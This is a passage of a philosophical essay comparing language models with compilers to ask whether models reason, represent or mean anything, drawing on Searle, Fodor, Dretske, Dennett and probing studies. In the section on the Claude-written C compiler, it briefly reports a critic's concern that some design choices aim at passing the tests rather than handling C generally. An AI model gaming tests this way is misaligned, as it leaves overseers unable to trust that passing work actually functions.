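Højer accepts that a model can compute more things when it writes out a chain of thought, but replies that it is "nonetheless a model optimizing a loss-function". This reply makes the second error in the redescription fallacy. The quoted description is also not quite right, because the training algorithm optimises the loss function by changing the weights, and the model is the result.

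In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguish systems that optimise from systems that have only been optimised. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, although people optimised its shape to keep water in a bottle. Training might produce a network that is an optimiser, or one that is more like a bottle cap. If it produces an optimiser, the objective inside may differ from the one the training algorithm used, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants but people want many other things too.

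An "optimising compiler" mostly doesn't optimise in this sense. Constant folding, for example, replaces `2 * 3` with `6` by applying a rule, without comparing alternatives. Some code generators do compare several sequences of instructions and pick the one with the lowest estimated cost, so they are optimisers in a limited way, but hardly anyone would say that this means they reason. So the fact that engineers optimised a model doesn't show that it searches for anything, and even if it does search, that isn't enough to show that it reasons.

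### A compiler that Claude wrote

Compilers are a simple counterexample to the arguments that a system reasons because of how it was made. A great deal of careful reasoning went into LLVM, and even more went into CompCert, most of which has been proved correct. If every product of reasoning had to be a reasoner, then compilers and bridges would reason.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a compiler, released in February 2026, that 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Rust. Each copy ran in a loop without internet access, starting a new task whenever it finished one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 140 million tokens at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long. It could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in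 most of the suites Carlini tried.

Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but he did most of the work on the tests. When the copies of Claude tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. So Carlini had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and compiling some of those with GCC instead narrowed it down. This let each copy work on a different bug.

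According to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's documentation, the compiler has 15 optimisation passes. They include constant folding, so it can turn `2 * 3` into `6`, as LLVM does. Claude wrote this compiler's version of the rule, whereas people wrote LLVM's. Claude may or may not have been reasoning when it wrote the rule, but we can know what the compiler does with `2 * 3` without settling that question. If LLVM doesn't reason, this compiler doesn't either, even though Claude wrote it.

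The compiler is also a problem for the inflationary argument's third premise, that a system reasons if it produces what people produce by reasoning and learned to do so from a record of human reasoning. Claude's compiler comes close to meeting both conditions. It reaches the same result for `f` as an attentive human reader, and its design comes from the programs and textbooks in Claude's training data. A defender will object that Claude did the learning and the compiler only received the results. That seems fair, but the defender then has to explain why it matters which of them learned. The natural answer is that learning changed something inside Claude that has no counterpart in the compiler. If so, the evidence for reasoning is that internal change, and the training is only a reason to expect the change.

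Training on human reasoning doesn't always teach a system much. A program that counts how often each letter occurs in a million proofs has learned from a record of human reasoning, but it has learned only letter frequencies.

The compiler is hard to interpret as evidence about Claude. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found a competent textbook design with "nothing novel" in it. Lattner, who started the LLVM project, recognised much of LLVM in the new compiler. He thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, but he doesn't fault it for this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. He is more worried by design choices that seem aimed at passing the tests rather than at handling C programs in general. Carlini reports that the code the compiler generates is slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Opus 4.6, which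 wrote the compiler, is also an old model by now, and later models have proved theorems that weren't in any textbook.

### What the source code leaves out

Even with a compiler, we can't always find out what the system does by reading its source code, as Thompson (1984) shows in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. A C compiler has to replace these two symbols with the character's numerical code, which in the usual ASCII character set is 10. Programmers normally write C compilers in C, and the relevant part looks roughly like this:

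```c
c = next();
if (c != '\\') return c;
c = next();
if (c == '\\') return '\\';
if (c == 'n')  return '\n';
```

The compiler's source code returns `'\n'` when it reads a backslash followed by an `n`. The number 10, the character code for a newline, doesn't appear in that code. It gets into the finished program because an earlier version of the compiler, which already replaced `\n` with 10, compiled the source code.

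Now suppose you want to add `\v`, the vertical tab. You can't write `return '\v'` yet, because the existing compiler would reject it. You look up its character code, write `return 11`, compile, and install the result. Then you change `11` to `'\v'` and compile again. Every compiler built this way will replace `\v` with 11, though 11 no longer appears in the source code. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

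Thompson then used the same trick to hide a back door. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it insert both alterations whenever it compiled a clean copy of the compiler. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and compilers built from that source would still add the back door.

In Thompson's example, history explains where the 11 came from, but you can find the number without knowing the history, by examining the compiled program's machine code. David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a way to detect the back door, also without knowing anything about the suspect compiler's past. You compile the clean source code with a second compiler that you trust, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no back door, it should turn that source code into an identical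 program, bit for bit.

A compiler's source code, like a model's training objective and training data, is thus a cause of the finished system but isn't guaranteed to describe everything the system does. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A compiler's source code usually describes the compiler's behavior very well, while a reader can learn almost nothing from a formula for next-token loss about what a particular network will do with `f`.

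### Where origin is good evidence

How a system was made is still sometimes the best evidence we have about how it gets its answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when people rewrote the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. The original riddle is all over the internet, so those models were probably matching the question to a familiar answer. They may still reason about other things, since people who can reason make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

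The design of a network can also limit what it can compute. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical results that establish such limits, under various constraints, for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. These results hold whatever the weights are, so more training can't overcome the limits, though a different design or a chain of thought sometimes can. But limits on which problems a system can solve don't show how it solves the others. People have limits too, such as being unable to multiply two 100-digit numbers at a glance.

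Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, tries to get more out of the design. He rejects the quick argument that models only do statistics or linear algebra, and looks instead for properties that hold for every transformer of a given kind. In most language models, each token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. So if $T$ is the network, $X$ a text and $X_{[n]}$ its first $n$ tokens,

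$$T(X_{[n]}) \approx T(X)_{[n]}.$$

Adding words to the end of a text doesn't change what the network does with the beginning. Compare "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but you can't tell which until you read the rest. Someone building a tree of the sentence's grammar would then go back and label the word, but the network can't go back. Klein concludes that transformers can handle lists but probably not trees, whereas human language relies on structures at least as rich as trees. If so, models produce language differently from us.

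The conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The vector for "giant" can draw on the vector for "fish", so it could record that "fish" was a noun without changing the earlier vector. Klein admits that this is possible in principle, but he sees no mechanism that would let each position carry the whole tree built up to that point. He confines the argument to very simple models and archived the paper as an unfinished draft, though he stands by its general line. Millière and Buckner report that trained models respond to the hierarchical structure of sentences, so those models either have such a mechanism or manage without it. A model that writes out its working can also write that "fish" is a noun here, and then use that note when it processes every later token.

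Klein suggests that transformers may take shortcuts instead, which is more interesting for the comparison with compilers. Suppose a machine goes into state A when it reads a 0 and into state B when it reads a 1. Given 0110, it passes through A, B, B, A in four steps. Replacing every 0 with an A and every 1 with a B, all at once, gives the same list in one step. Klein draws on work by Liu and colleagues showing that many step-by-step processes have shortcuts like this, and that transformers are well suited to learning them. A model might therefore produce the results of a sequence of steps without going through them. That should make us careful about assuming that a model took the steps a human would, but it needn't count against reasoning, since a child who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by making 50 pairs that each sum to 101 also skips most of the steps.

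### Swampman

So far, a system's origin has served as evidence about what happens inside it. An exclusion argument depends on the stronger claim that the right history is a requirement. The standard test case comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy papers, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that this Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by its words. It can't recognise his friends, for example, because it has never met them.

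Suppose the same accident happened to machines. A power surge fills a blank disk with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a language model, and another surge produces a perfect copy of Clang. The accidental model would answer questions about `f` exactly as the original does, passing through the same internal states, and the accidental Clang would compile `f` to a multiplication by 8, as the original does. Anything that depends only on which states lead to which is the same for the copies as for the originals. If a bare inferential transition needs no more than that, the accidental model makes one whenever the original does.

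What a thing is *for*, however, seems to depend on how it came about. On one popular view, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping blood. An accidental heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, so it couldn't malfunction. Likewise, miscompiling a program is a bug in Clang because people made Clang to preserve what programs do. It is less clear that the accidental copy of Clang could have bugs. The Play-Doh argument similarly makes a product's function depend on how people developed it. It therefore implies that the accidental model isn't a question-answerer, or even a next-token predictor, although it would be just as useful as the original.

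Some theories of meaning also hold that what a state is about depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. If one of these theories is right, and reasoning requires states that are about something, then neither Swampman nor the accidental model reasons. Many people find this hard to believe of Swampman, who behaves just as Davidson would, and they take it as a reason to reject such theories.

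Either way, the Swampman case does little to support scepticism about real models, because real models have a history. Training kept changes to the weights that improved prediction and often, at a later stage, changes that led to correct answers. Compilers have a history too, since programmers kept the code that worked. A sceptic who thinks reasoning requires the right history would have to explain what is wrong with the one language models have.

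## Meaning: whether symbols are about anything for the machine that processes them

If you infer from the rain that the streets are wet, you go from a thought about rain to a thought about streets. The OCaml compiler gets $b$ from $a \to b$ and $a$, but these letters don't seem to be about anything, at least not for the compiler. Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality* (which has nothing to do with acting on purpose), and many think a process without it can't be reasoning.

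According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the philosopher Franz Brentano claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena refer to something as their object and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything similar."

The contrast is easiest to see in mistakes. You can search for Atlantis, which doesn't exist, and you can believe that it rained when it didn't. Ordinary physical relations aren't like that. You can't kick a football that doesn't exist, and a footprint can't be mistaken about the foot that made it. In a merely mechanical process, each state causes the next, as one falling domino knocks over another, and no state is true or false. Such a process has no premises, because premises can support a conclusion only if they can be true.

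A map of Leeds is about Leeds, but it has only *derived* intentionality, because its makers and users give the lines their meaning. A belief about Leeds seems to need nobody to interpret it, although Dennett denies that this difference is deep. A variable in a C program also has derived intentionality. It may stand for a number of apples because the programmer decided that it would. It is harder to say whether anything in a compiler or a language model is about something without people giving it that meaning.

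### The compiler as a model of understanding

In the 1970s, compilers entered this debate as a model of how people understand language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking takes place in an inner language, Mentalese, with its own words and grammar. Critics objected that this leads to a regress. On a popular view, understanding the English word "cat" requires representing that it denotes cats, and on Fodor's theory you do that in Mentalese. But then you would also have to understand the Mentalese word for cats, which seems to require a third language, and so on.

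Fodor answered by comparing the brain to a computer. A computer can run a C program because a compiler translates it into machine code, but nothing translates the machine code. Engineers built the chip so that when the instruction for multiplying by 8 arrives, the circuits multiply by 8. Translation stops at the language the machine is built to run, and Mentalese could be that language for the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the now standard form of the reply, which is that people think in Mentalese but don't interpret it. The way out of Lewis Carroll's regress was similar, since a rule had to be something that runs rather than another premise.

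The reply stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why the Mentalese word for cats is about cats and not about dogs. A theory of Mentalese can describe how the meaning of a complex thought depends on the meanings of its parts, but it needs another theory to explain how the simplest parts get their meanings.

In 1977, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird used the compiler to explain meaning. Fowler (2015), in *Mental models and meaning*, describes this as a "compile and execute" theory. On this theory, when you hear "Shut that door", you compile the sentence into a program in the mind's own code, which you can then run to shut the door. One attraction of the theory is that it separates understanding a command from obeying it, since you can compile the command and decline to execute it.

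Fodor attacked the theory in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the paper as aimed at AI in general and this kind of theory in particular. A compiler's output is a set of instructions about the machine's own states, such as which number to put in which register. If understanding "Shut that door" were like compiling, you would translate a sentence about a door into instructions about your own inner states, and the theory would not explain how either the sentence or the instructions come to be about the door.

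The C function `f` multiplies `y` by 8. Its author may have wanted the number of legs on `y` spiders or the number of bits in `y` bytes. The compiled code is identical in both cases, so it does not record which one the author meant.

The philosopher David Lewis had made a related complaint in 1970 about linguists who explained meaning by translating English into a notation of "semantic markers". He argued that you could know how to translate a sentence into this notation, which he called "Markerese", without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true, and that translating it into Latin might serve as well. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

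A defender of Johnson-Laird can point out that some programs reach outside the machine. Take a heating controller that contains this line:

```c
if (temp < 18) boiler_on();
```

The compiled code reads a number from one address and writes to another. An electrician has connected a thermometer to the first and a boiler to the second, so what the program does depends on the room's temperature. But that dependence comes from the electrician's wiring, and the same code would respond to pressure if a pressure gauge replaced the thermometer. Fodor therefore seems right that compiling a program doesn't make its symbols refer to anything, though the example suggests that causes outside the program might.

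Johnson-Laird changed his theory too. Fowler recounts that he came to see the early version as relating language only "to itself", and that from the 1980s he held that people understand sentences by building mental models. If you hear that Katie is to the left of Phil and that Kath is to the left of Katie, you construct something like a row:

```
Kath   Katie   Phil
```

You can then read off that Kath is to the left of Phil, even though nobody told you so. On the later theory, the row is about these people because its parts stand in the same relations as they do. That can't be the whole explanation, since any three books on a shelf match the row equally well. Millière and Buckner point out that matching structures are everywhere, and that a match gives a state content only if the system's success depends on it.

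### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs lack meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He knows no Chinese, so he identifies the symbols only by their shapes and follows the rules to decide which ones to hand out in response. The people outside call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones they get back "answers", and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes it wouldn't understand either.

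Fowler sets out the argument that Searle later put behind the story, which is roughly this:

1. Programs are syntactic, which means that they operate on the form of symbols.
2. Minds have semantics, which means that thoughts have meaning.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not minds.

The journal printed 26 responses with the paper. The most popular, the systems reply, is that Searle plays the part of the processor, which nobody thinks understands anything. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

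Searle's critics can reply that running a system isn't the same as being it. A Mac can run a simulated Windows PC, and the simulated PC can crash while the Mac keeps running. Similarly, something might be true of the Chinese speaker that Searle simulates without being true of Searle. So even if Searle doesn't understand, it doesn't follow that nothing there understands. But this reply gives no reason to think that the simulated speaker does understand.

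Fowler suggests treating the story as a reminder, not a proof, that syntax isn't enough for semantics. The story doesn't distinguish language models from compilers. If Searle had a rulebook for compiling C, with a table that lists `6` beside `2 * 3`, he could turn `f` into correct machine code without knowing what a number is. Both machines run programs, so if Searle's argument works, it applies to both. That helps the deflationary argument, whose second premise is that the two machines are alike in every relevant respect.

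But the third premise is about syntax *by itself*, and real machines also have a history and connections to other things. A language model's weights came from text that people wrote about cats and trains, and a robot can have cameras. Searle replied that a robot's camera would only send more symbols into the room. But an optic nerve also sends only electrical pulses into the skull, and Searle agrees that people can think about what they see.

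### Whether the machine has symbols at all

The Chinese room takes for granted that a computer processes symbols. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of an address from about 1990, withdraws that concession. If you open a computer, you find voltages, not 0s and 1s. Someone has to decide which voltages count as which symbols. A common electronic component shows how much can depend on the decision:

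| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the component computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same component computes "or".

Searle argues that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because somewhere in it there is a pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the program. He concludes that people assign computation to physical objects rather than discover it in them. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. A computer is likewise only built to behave "exactly as if it were following rules". If he is right, the OCaml compiler applied modus ponens only in the sense that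 its users interpret it that way.

The main reply is that running a program also involves what would have happened with different inputs. If you had written `2 * 2` in `f`, the compiler would have produced different code. No change to the wall would count as making that edit and getting that result. Searle accepts that a stricter definition requiring causal relations between a program's states can probably exclude the wall. He thinks this doesn't help, because whether a state counts as a symbol still depends on an observer.

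He is right about the labels, but under either labelling, the component's output is high only when both inputs are high, whether or not anyone observes it. A compiler has an enormous number of such regularities. They are enough to make it a fact about the machine that states of one kind lead to states of another, but not enough to make those states about anything.

### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

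Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' sentences have no meaning either:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. Therefore the sentences they produce are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to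 infinitely many possible languages. It is enough, even without a deliberate intention, that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that the first explains why she used the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise partly by arguing that a model turns "bat" into the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the model could determine which kind its own sentences are about. But the vector is the same only when it enters the first layer, before attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. After that, a model can have different vectors for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket, and those vectors affect what it writes. That is fairly close to having two concepts that explain the use of one word. Their better objection is that people could interpret any set of vectors in many ways, but the same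 seems true of patterns of activity in neurons.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe someone who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Her word refers to him because its history runs back through the web page and other people to Peano. The words in a model's training text also have such histories.

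Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that you have to intend to use a name as the people you got it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Jessica Pepp argues that borrowing a reference doesn't require an intention.

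A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, means what the original does, although the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that language models' sentences get their meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves a text somebody wrote, whereas a model produces new ones. They think readers merely pretend that a competent speaker wrote a model's sentences, as you might if an ant crawling in sand traced English words by chance. The pretence is useful because it often leads readers to true beliefs.

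Compilers produce new sentences too. If you misspell a variable, Clang reports the use of an undeclared identifier, `bananna`. Someone at LLVM wrote most of that message as a template years before your program existed. Nobody intended this sentence, yet it is about your program, and it would be false if a bug had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that it gets its meaning from the template's author. If so, the developers who train a model to answer in English might also give its sentences meaning, even though they can't foresee them.

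Either way, this would be derived meaning. A printed proof also has derived meaning, but the paper it is printed on isn't reasoning. So a model's sentences could be meaningful even if nothing inside the model was about anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last argument is about the model's internal workings. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and would write the same sentences. They conclude that what the words mean makes no difference to what the model does.

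### Meaning that explains behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske had raised this worry about machines in general in "Machines and the Mental" (1985). He argued that a machine's symbols have to mean something to the machine itself, so that their meaning helps explain what it does. In a later example, he described a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had been nonsense. Similarly, the compiler would have turned `f` into a multiplication by 8 even if `f` had had nothing to do with spiders.

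The obvious reply is that people fail this test too. A neuron responds to chemicals and voltages, not to what they mean. If a state's meaning explains nothing whenever its physical properties are enough to cause what follows, then a person's belief that it is raining never explains why they go indoors.

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to answer this. It distinguishes why a state caused a certain movement from why the system came to be organised so that states of that kind cause movements of that kind. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on. Some state in its brain responds to monarchs, and learning connected that state to avoidance because it responds to monarchs. The chemistry explains how the bird turns away on a particular day, while what the state indicates explains why it causes avoidance at all.

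This also weakens the argument from English\*. If the bird had lived where a different poisonous insect looked just like a monarch, it would have developed the same brain, but its state would have been about the other insect. Two creatures can be alike inside and have thoughts about different things because they learned in different surroundings, and it doesn't follow that their thoughts are about nothing.

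### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must vary reliably with the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that changing the state changes what the system does in a way that makes sense.

These two conditions don't yet allow for mistakes. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. So most theories add that a state represents what it has the *function* of responding to. Evolution or learning can give the state the function of responding to flies by preserving it because it succeeded with them. The frog is then wrong when a bee sets it off. Such theories have the awkward consequence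 for Swampman described earlier. Millière and Buckner add that in some artificial systems the designers' intentions might supply the function.

Researchers can test whether a neural network holds a piece of information and whether it uses that information. For example, a language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is", because the subject is plural. To check whether the model holds this information, researchers train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to predict from the model's vectors whether the subject is singular or plural. To check whether the model uses it, they remove only that information from the vectors. In one such experiment, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

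Researchers can also test for error once a theory specifies what the state is supposed to track. Suppose the model writes "are" after a singular subject, and the probe shows that its internal state represented the subject as plural. If changing the state to singular makes the model write "is", a false representation probably caused the mistake.

Beliefs require more than this, because a belief can be about any subject and is supposed to be true. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, coherent with other such states, readable by a single method across different subjects, and used by the model to guide its output.

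### The entry for x

A compiler keeps a *symbol table*, a list of the names in a program and what the compiler has worked out about each. For `f` it looks something like this:

```
name   kind        type
f      function    int → int
y      parameter   int
x      variable    int
```

The last row records that `x` is an integer. The entry carries information because it changes if you change the declaration to `double x` (`double` is a type for numbers with a fractional part). The compiler also uses the entry. If an engineer overwrote it with `double` while the compiler was running with optimisation off, the compiler would produce a different machine instruction for the test `x > 5`.

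The entry can also be wrong. C allows a second variable called `x` inside an inner block:

```c
int x = 6;
{
    double x = 0.5;
    if (x > 0) puts("positive");
}
```

A faulty compiler might record the inner `x` as an integer. It would then truncate 0.5 to 0, the test would fail, and the program would print nothing. Correcting the entry would make the program print "positive". Compiler engineers would call this check ordinary debugging, and the same check would reveal a false representation of a plural in a language model.

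The entry does just as well on the four conditions for belief-like states:

| Condition | The entry "x is an integer" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Entries match the declarations in practically every program. |
| Coherence | If a block declares `x` as both `int` and `double`, the compiler rejects the program. |
| Uniformity | Every entry has the same format, whether the program handles payrolls or chess. |
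| Use | The compiler consults the entry to check the code and choose instructions. |

The entry is about a variable in source code, not about apples, even if `x` is a number of apples to the programmer. Source code is outside the compiler, and the compiler can get it wrong, so the entry is about more than the machine's own registers, although Fodor's argument might suggest otherwise.

### The same tests on a language model

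Language models meet the conditions for representation fairly well, at least for grammar. The best evidence that a model of this type can represent something beyond the order of its tokens comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. Researchers could still use probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's vectors. When they altered the vectors to flip one piece, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board, even though that position had not occurred in the game. Later work suggests that the network tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single procedure.

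Models do worse on the conditions for belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. When they added "not" to the statements, the probes did worse than chance. A probe might instead be detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together. It would then class both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It would also class "Paris is not in Spain" as false, so it would get nearly every negated statement wrong.

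The probes may have missed a belief-like state in the model, and the results are from 2024. But nobody needs a probe to find a compiler's entry for `x`, because programmers designed a place to store it.

The function of a model's states is also open to dispute. Training on next-token prediction rewards states that keep track of words, so those states might be about words only. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training changes this, because when human judges prefer factually accurate answers, training favours states that help the model get the facts right. On this view, a model doesn't need cameras or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough. One can object that judges reward what they *believe* to be accurate. This objection is weaker for programming, where developers often reward a model only if its code runs and passes tests. That training could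 favour a state that registers whether `x` is an integer because it does so correctly. The state would then be about the same thing as the compiler's entry.

### What the compiler's success shows

One could accept the result and say that compilers represent the programs they compile. That seems harmless. If "intentionality" covers anything that meets the three conditions, Brentano was wrong to deny it to physical phenomena, and representing something is much easier than thinking about it. But anyone who argues that a language model thinks *because* probes and interventions reveal representations in it would then have to say that Clang thinks too.

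It is harder to accept that Clang believes that `x` is an integer. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are meant to be necessary for a belief-like state, and the symbol table suggests that they aren't sufficient for belief. Perhaps the entry for `x` has too few uses to count as a belief. If you believe that `x` is an integer, you can use that belief to answer an exam question or correct a colleague. The compiler's entry affects little besides error messages and machine code. By this standard a language model has a stronger claim to belief than a compiler, since it can use what it registers about `x` to fix the program, explain the fix or write a poem about it.

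Perhaps, instead, the compiler's entry has a standard of correctness only because of the compiler's makers, and it counts as wrong when it disagrees with the declaration because they intended the two to match. Dretske's later test, whether a state's meaning helps explain what the state does, separates the compiler more sharply from a language model. The entry leads to integer instructions because programmers understood what it would indicate and wrote the code accordingly, so its meaning explains the instructions only through their understanding. Nobody did this for a language model's states. Training gave those states their effects because the effects improved the output. If the states improved it by tracking something, then what they track helps explain what the model does.

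Models and compilers differ in this respect, and if reasoning requires symbols that mean something to the machine itself, the difference counts against the second premise of the deflationary argument. It doesn't show that models reason, because much simpler systems have the same advantage over a compiler. A spam filter trained on examples has states that respond to offers of free money, and training connected those states to the junk folder because they respond to such offers.

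## Intentional description: when it helps to say that a machine believes or assumes

Programmers say that a compiler "thinks" a variable is an integer or "wants" a semicolon because talking this way helps them predict what it will do. They don't first work out whether anything inside the compiler is about integers or semicolons. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this kind of usefulness. On his theory, something has beliefs as long as we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a believer.

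If Dennett is right, language models may have beliefs regardless of what their vectors represent. Having beliefs would satisfy part of Boghossian's taking condition for reasoning. But on Dennett's view, compilers might have beliefs too.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out in detail. From the *physical stance*, you apply the laws of physics to whatever the system is made of, as you would for a rock sliding down a slope. From the *design stance*, you ignore the physical details and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what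 it wants.

One of Dennett's early examples was a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the voltages in its chips is hopeless, and working through its program by hand could take years. But if you assume that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win, you can predict at once that it will take your queen if you leave it undefended. If the program has a bug, this prediction may fail, and you need the design stance to find out why.

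Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on who is predicting it. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in a chess player's body would not need to mention the player's beliefs. Still, jbkjr stresses that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. Dennett also thinks that the calculating being could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she dials a number to order shares, and still miss that many other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

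### Two black boxes

*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 2010) describes a case where the physical details are all available but don't help. Scientists find two boxes joined by a wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash, and pressing *b* makes the green one flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits along the wire. If the scientists change a single bit of a string, the amber light almost always flashes instead.

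Each box contains an ordinary computer, and the scientists can trace every step from a particular message to the light. They still can't work out what the red messages have in common, or predict the colour of a new message without running it through box B.

Then the builders, Al and Bo, explain. Each box has a large database of facts and a program that deduces more facts from them. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes amber if the message isn't proper English. Now anybody can compose a message that makes box B flash red ("Houses are bigger than peanuts") or green ("New York is the capital of Spain").

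Dennett accepts that some monstrously complicated description of the bit patterns would also separate red from green. But nobody could write it down or use it to produce new examples, while "true" and "false" come very close to doing the job in one word each. (They aren't exact, because box B responds to what its database counts as true, and the databases contain a few mistakes.)

Some philosophers in the story object that the boxes only behave "as if" their messages were true or false. Al and Bo reply that nobody would say "as if" if the scientists had found the two of them inside the boxes, doing the same thing by hand. I doubt this would persuade anyone who thinks a machine's symbols get their meaning from its makers, because on that view it matters a great deal whether the makers are inside the boxes.

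Suppose you connect the compiler Clang to two lights, so that green flashes if a file compiles and red if it doesn't. Changing one character of a working program will often make the red light flash. Scientists who had never heard of C would be baffled at first, but the explanation would be a set of rules about grammar and types, which are the same whatever the program is for. To predict box B, however, you have to know that New York isn't the capital of Spain. You need the same sort of knowledge to predict how a good language model will answer a question about Spain, so words like "true" are more useful for describing models than for describing compilers.

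jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, takes the comparison with models further. Imagine that engineers train a language model to predict the lights, and that it does well on new messages. The likeliest explanation is that it has learned to decode the messages and check them against what it absorbed from its earlier training, because that is much the most economical way to succeed. A small version of the model Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, far too many to store. Like the impossible size of Block's lookup table, this rules out pure memorisation, but not a mixture of general methods and stored answers.

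### Beliefs for engineers

Computer scientists reached similar ideas for practical reasons. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that saying a machine believes something is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

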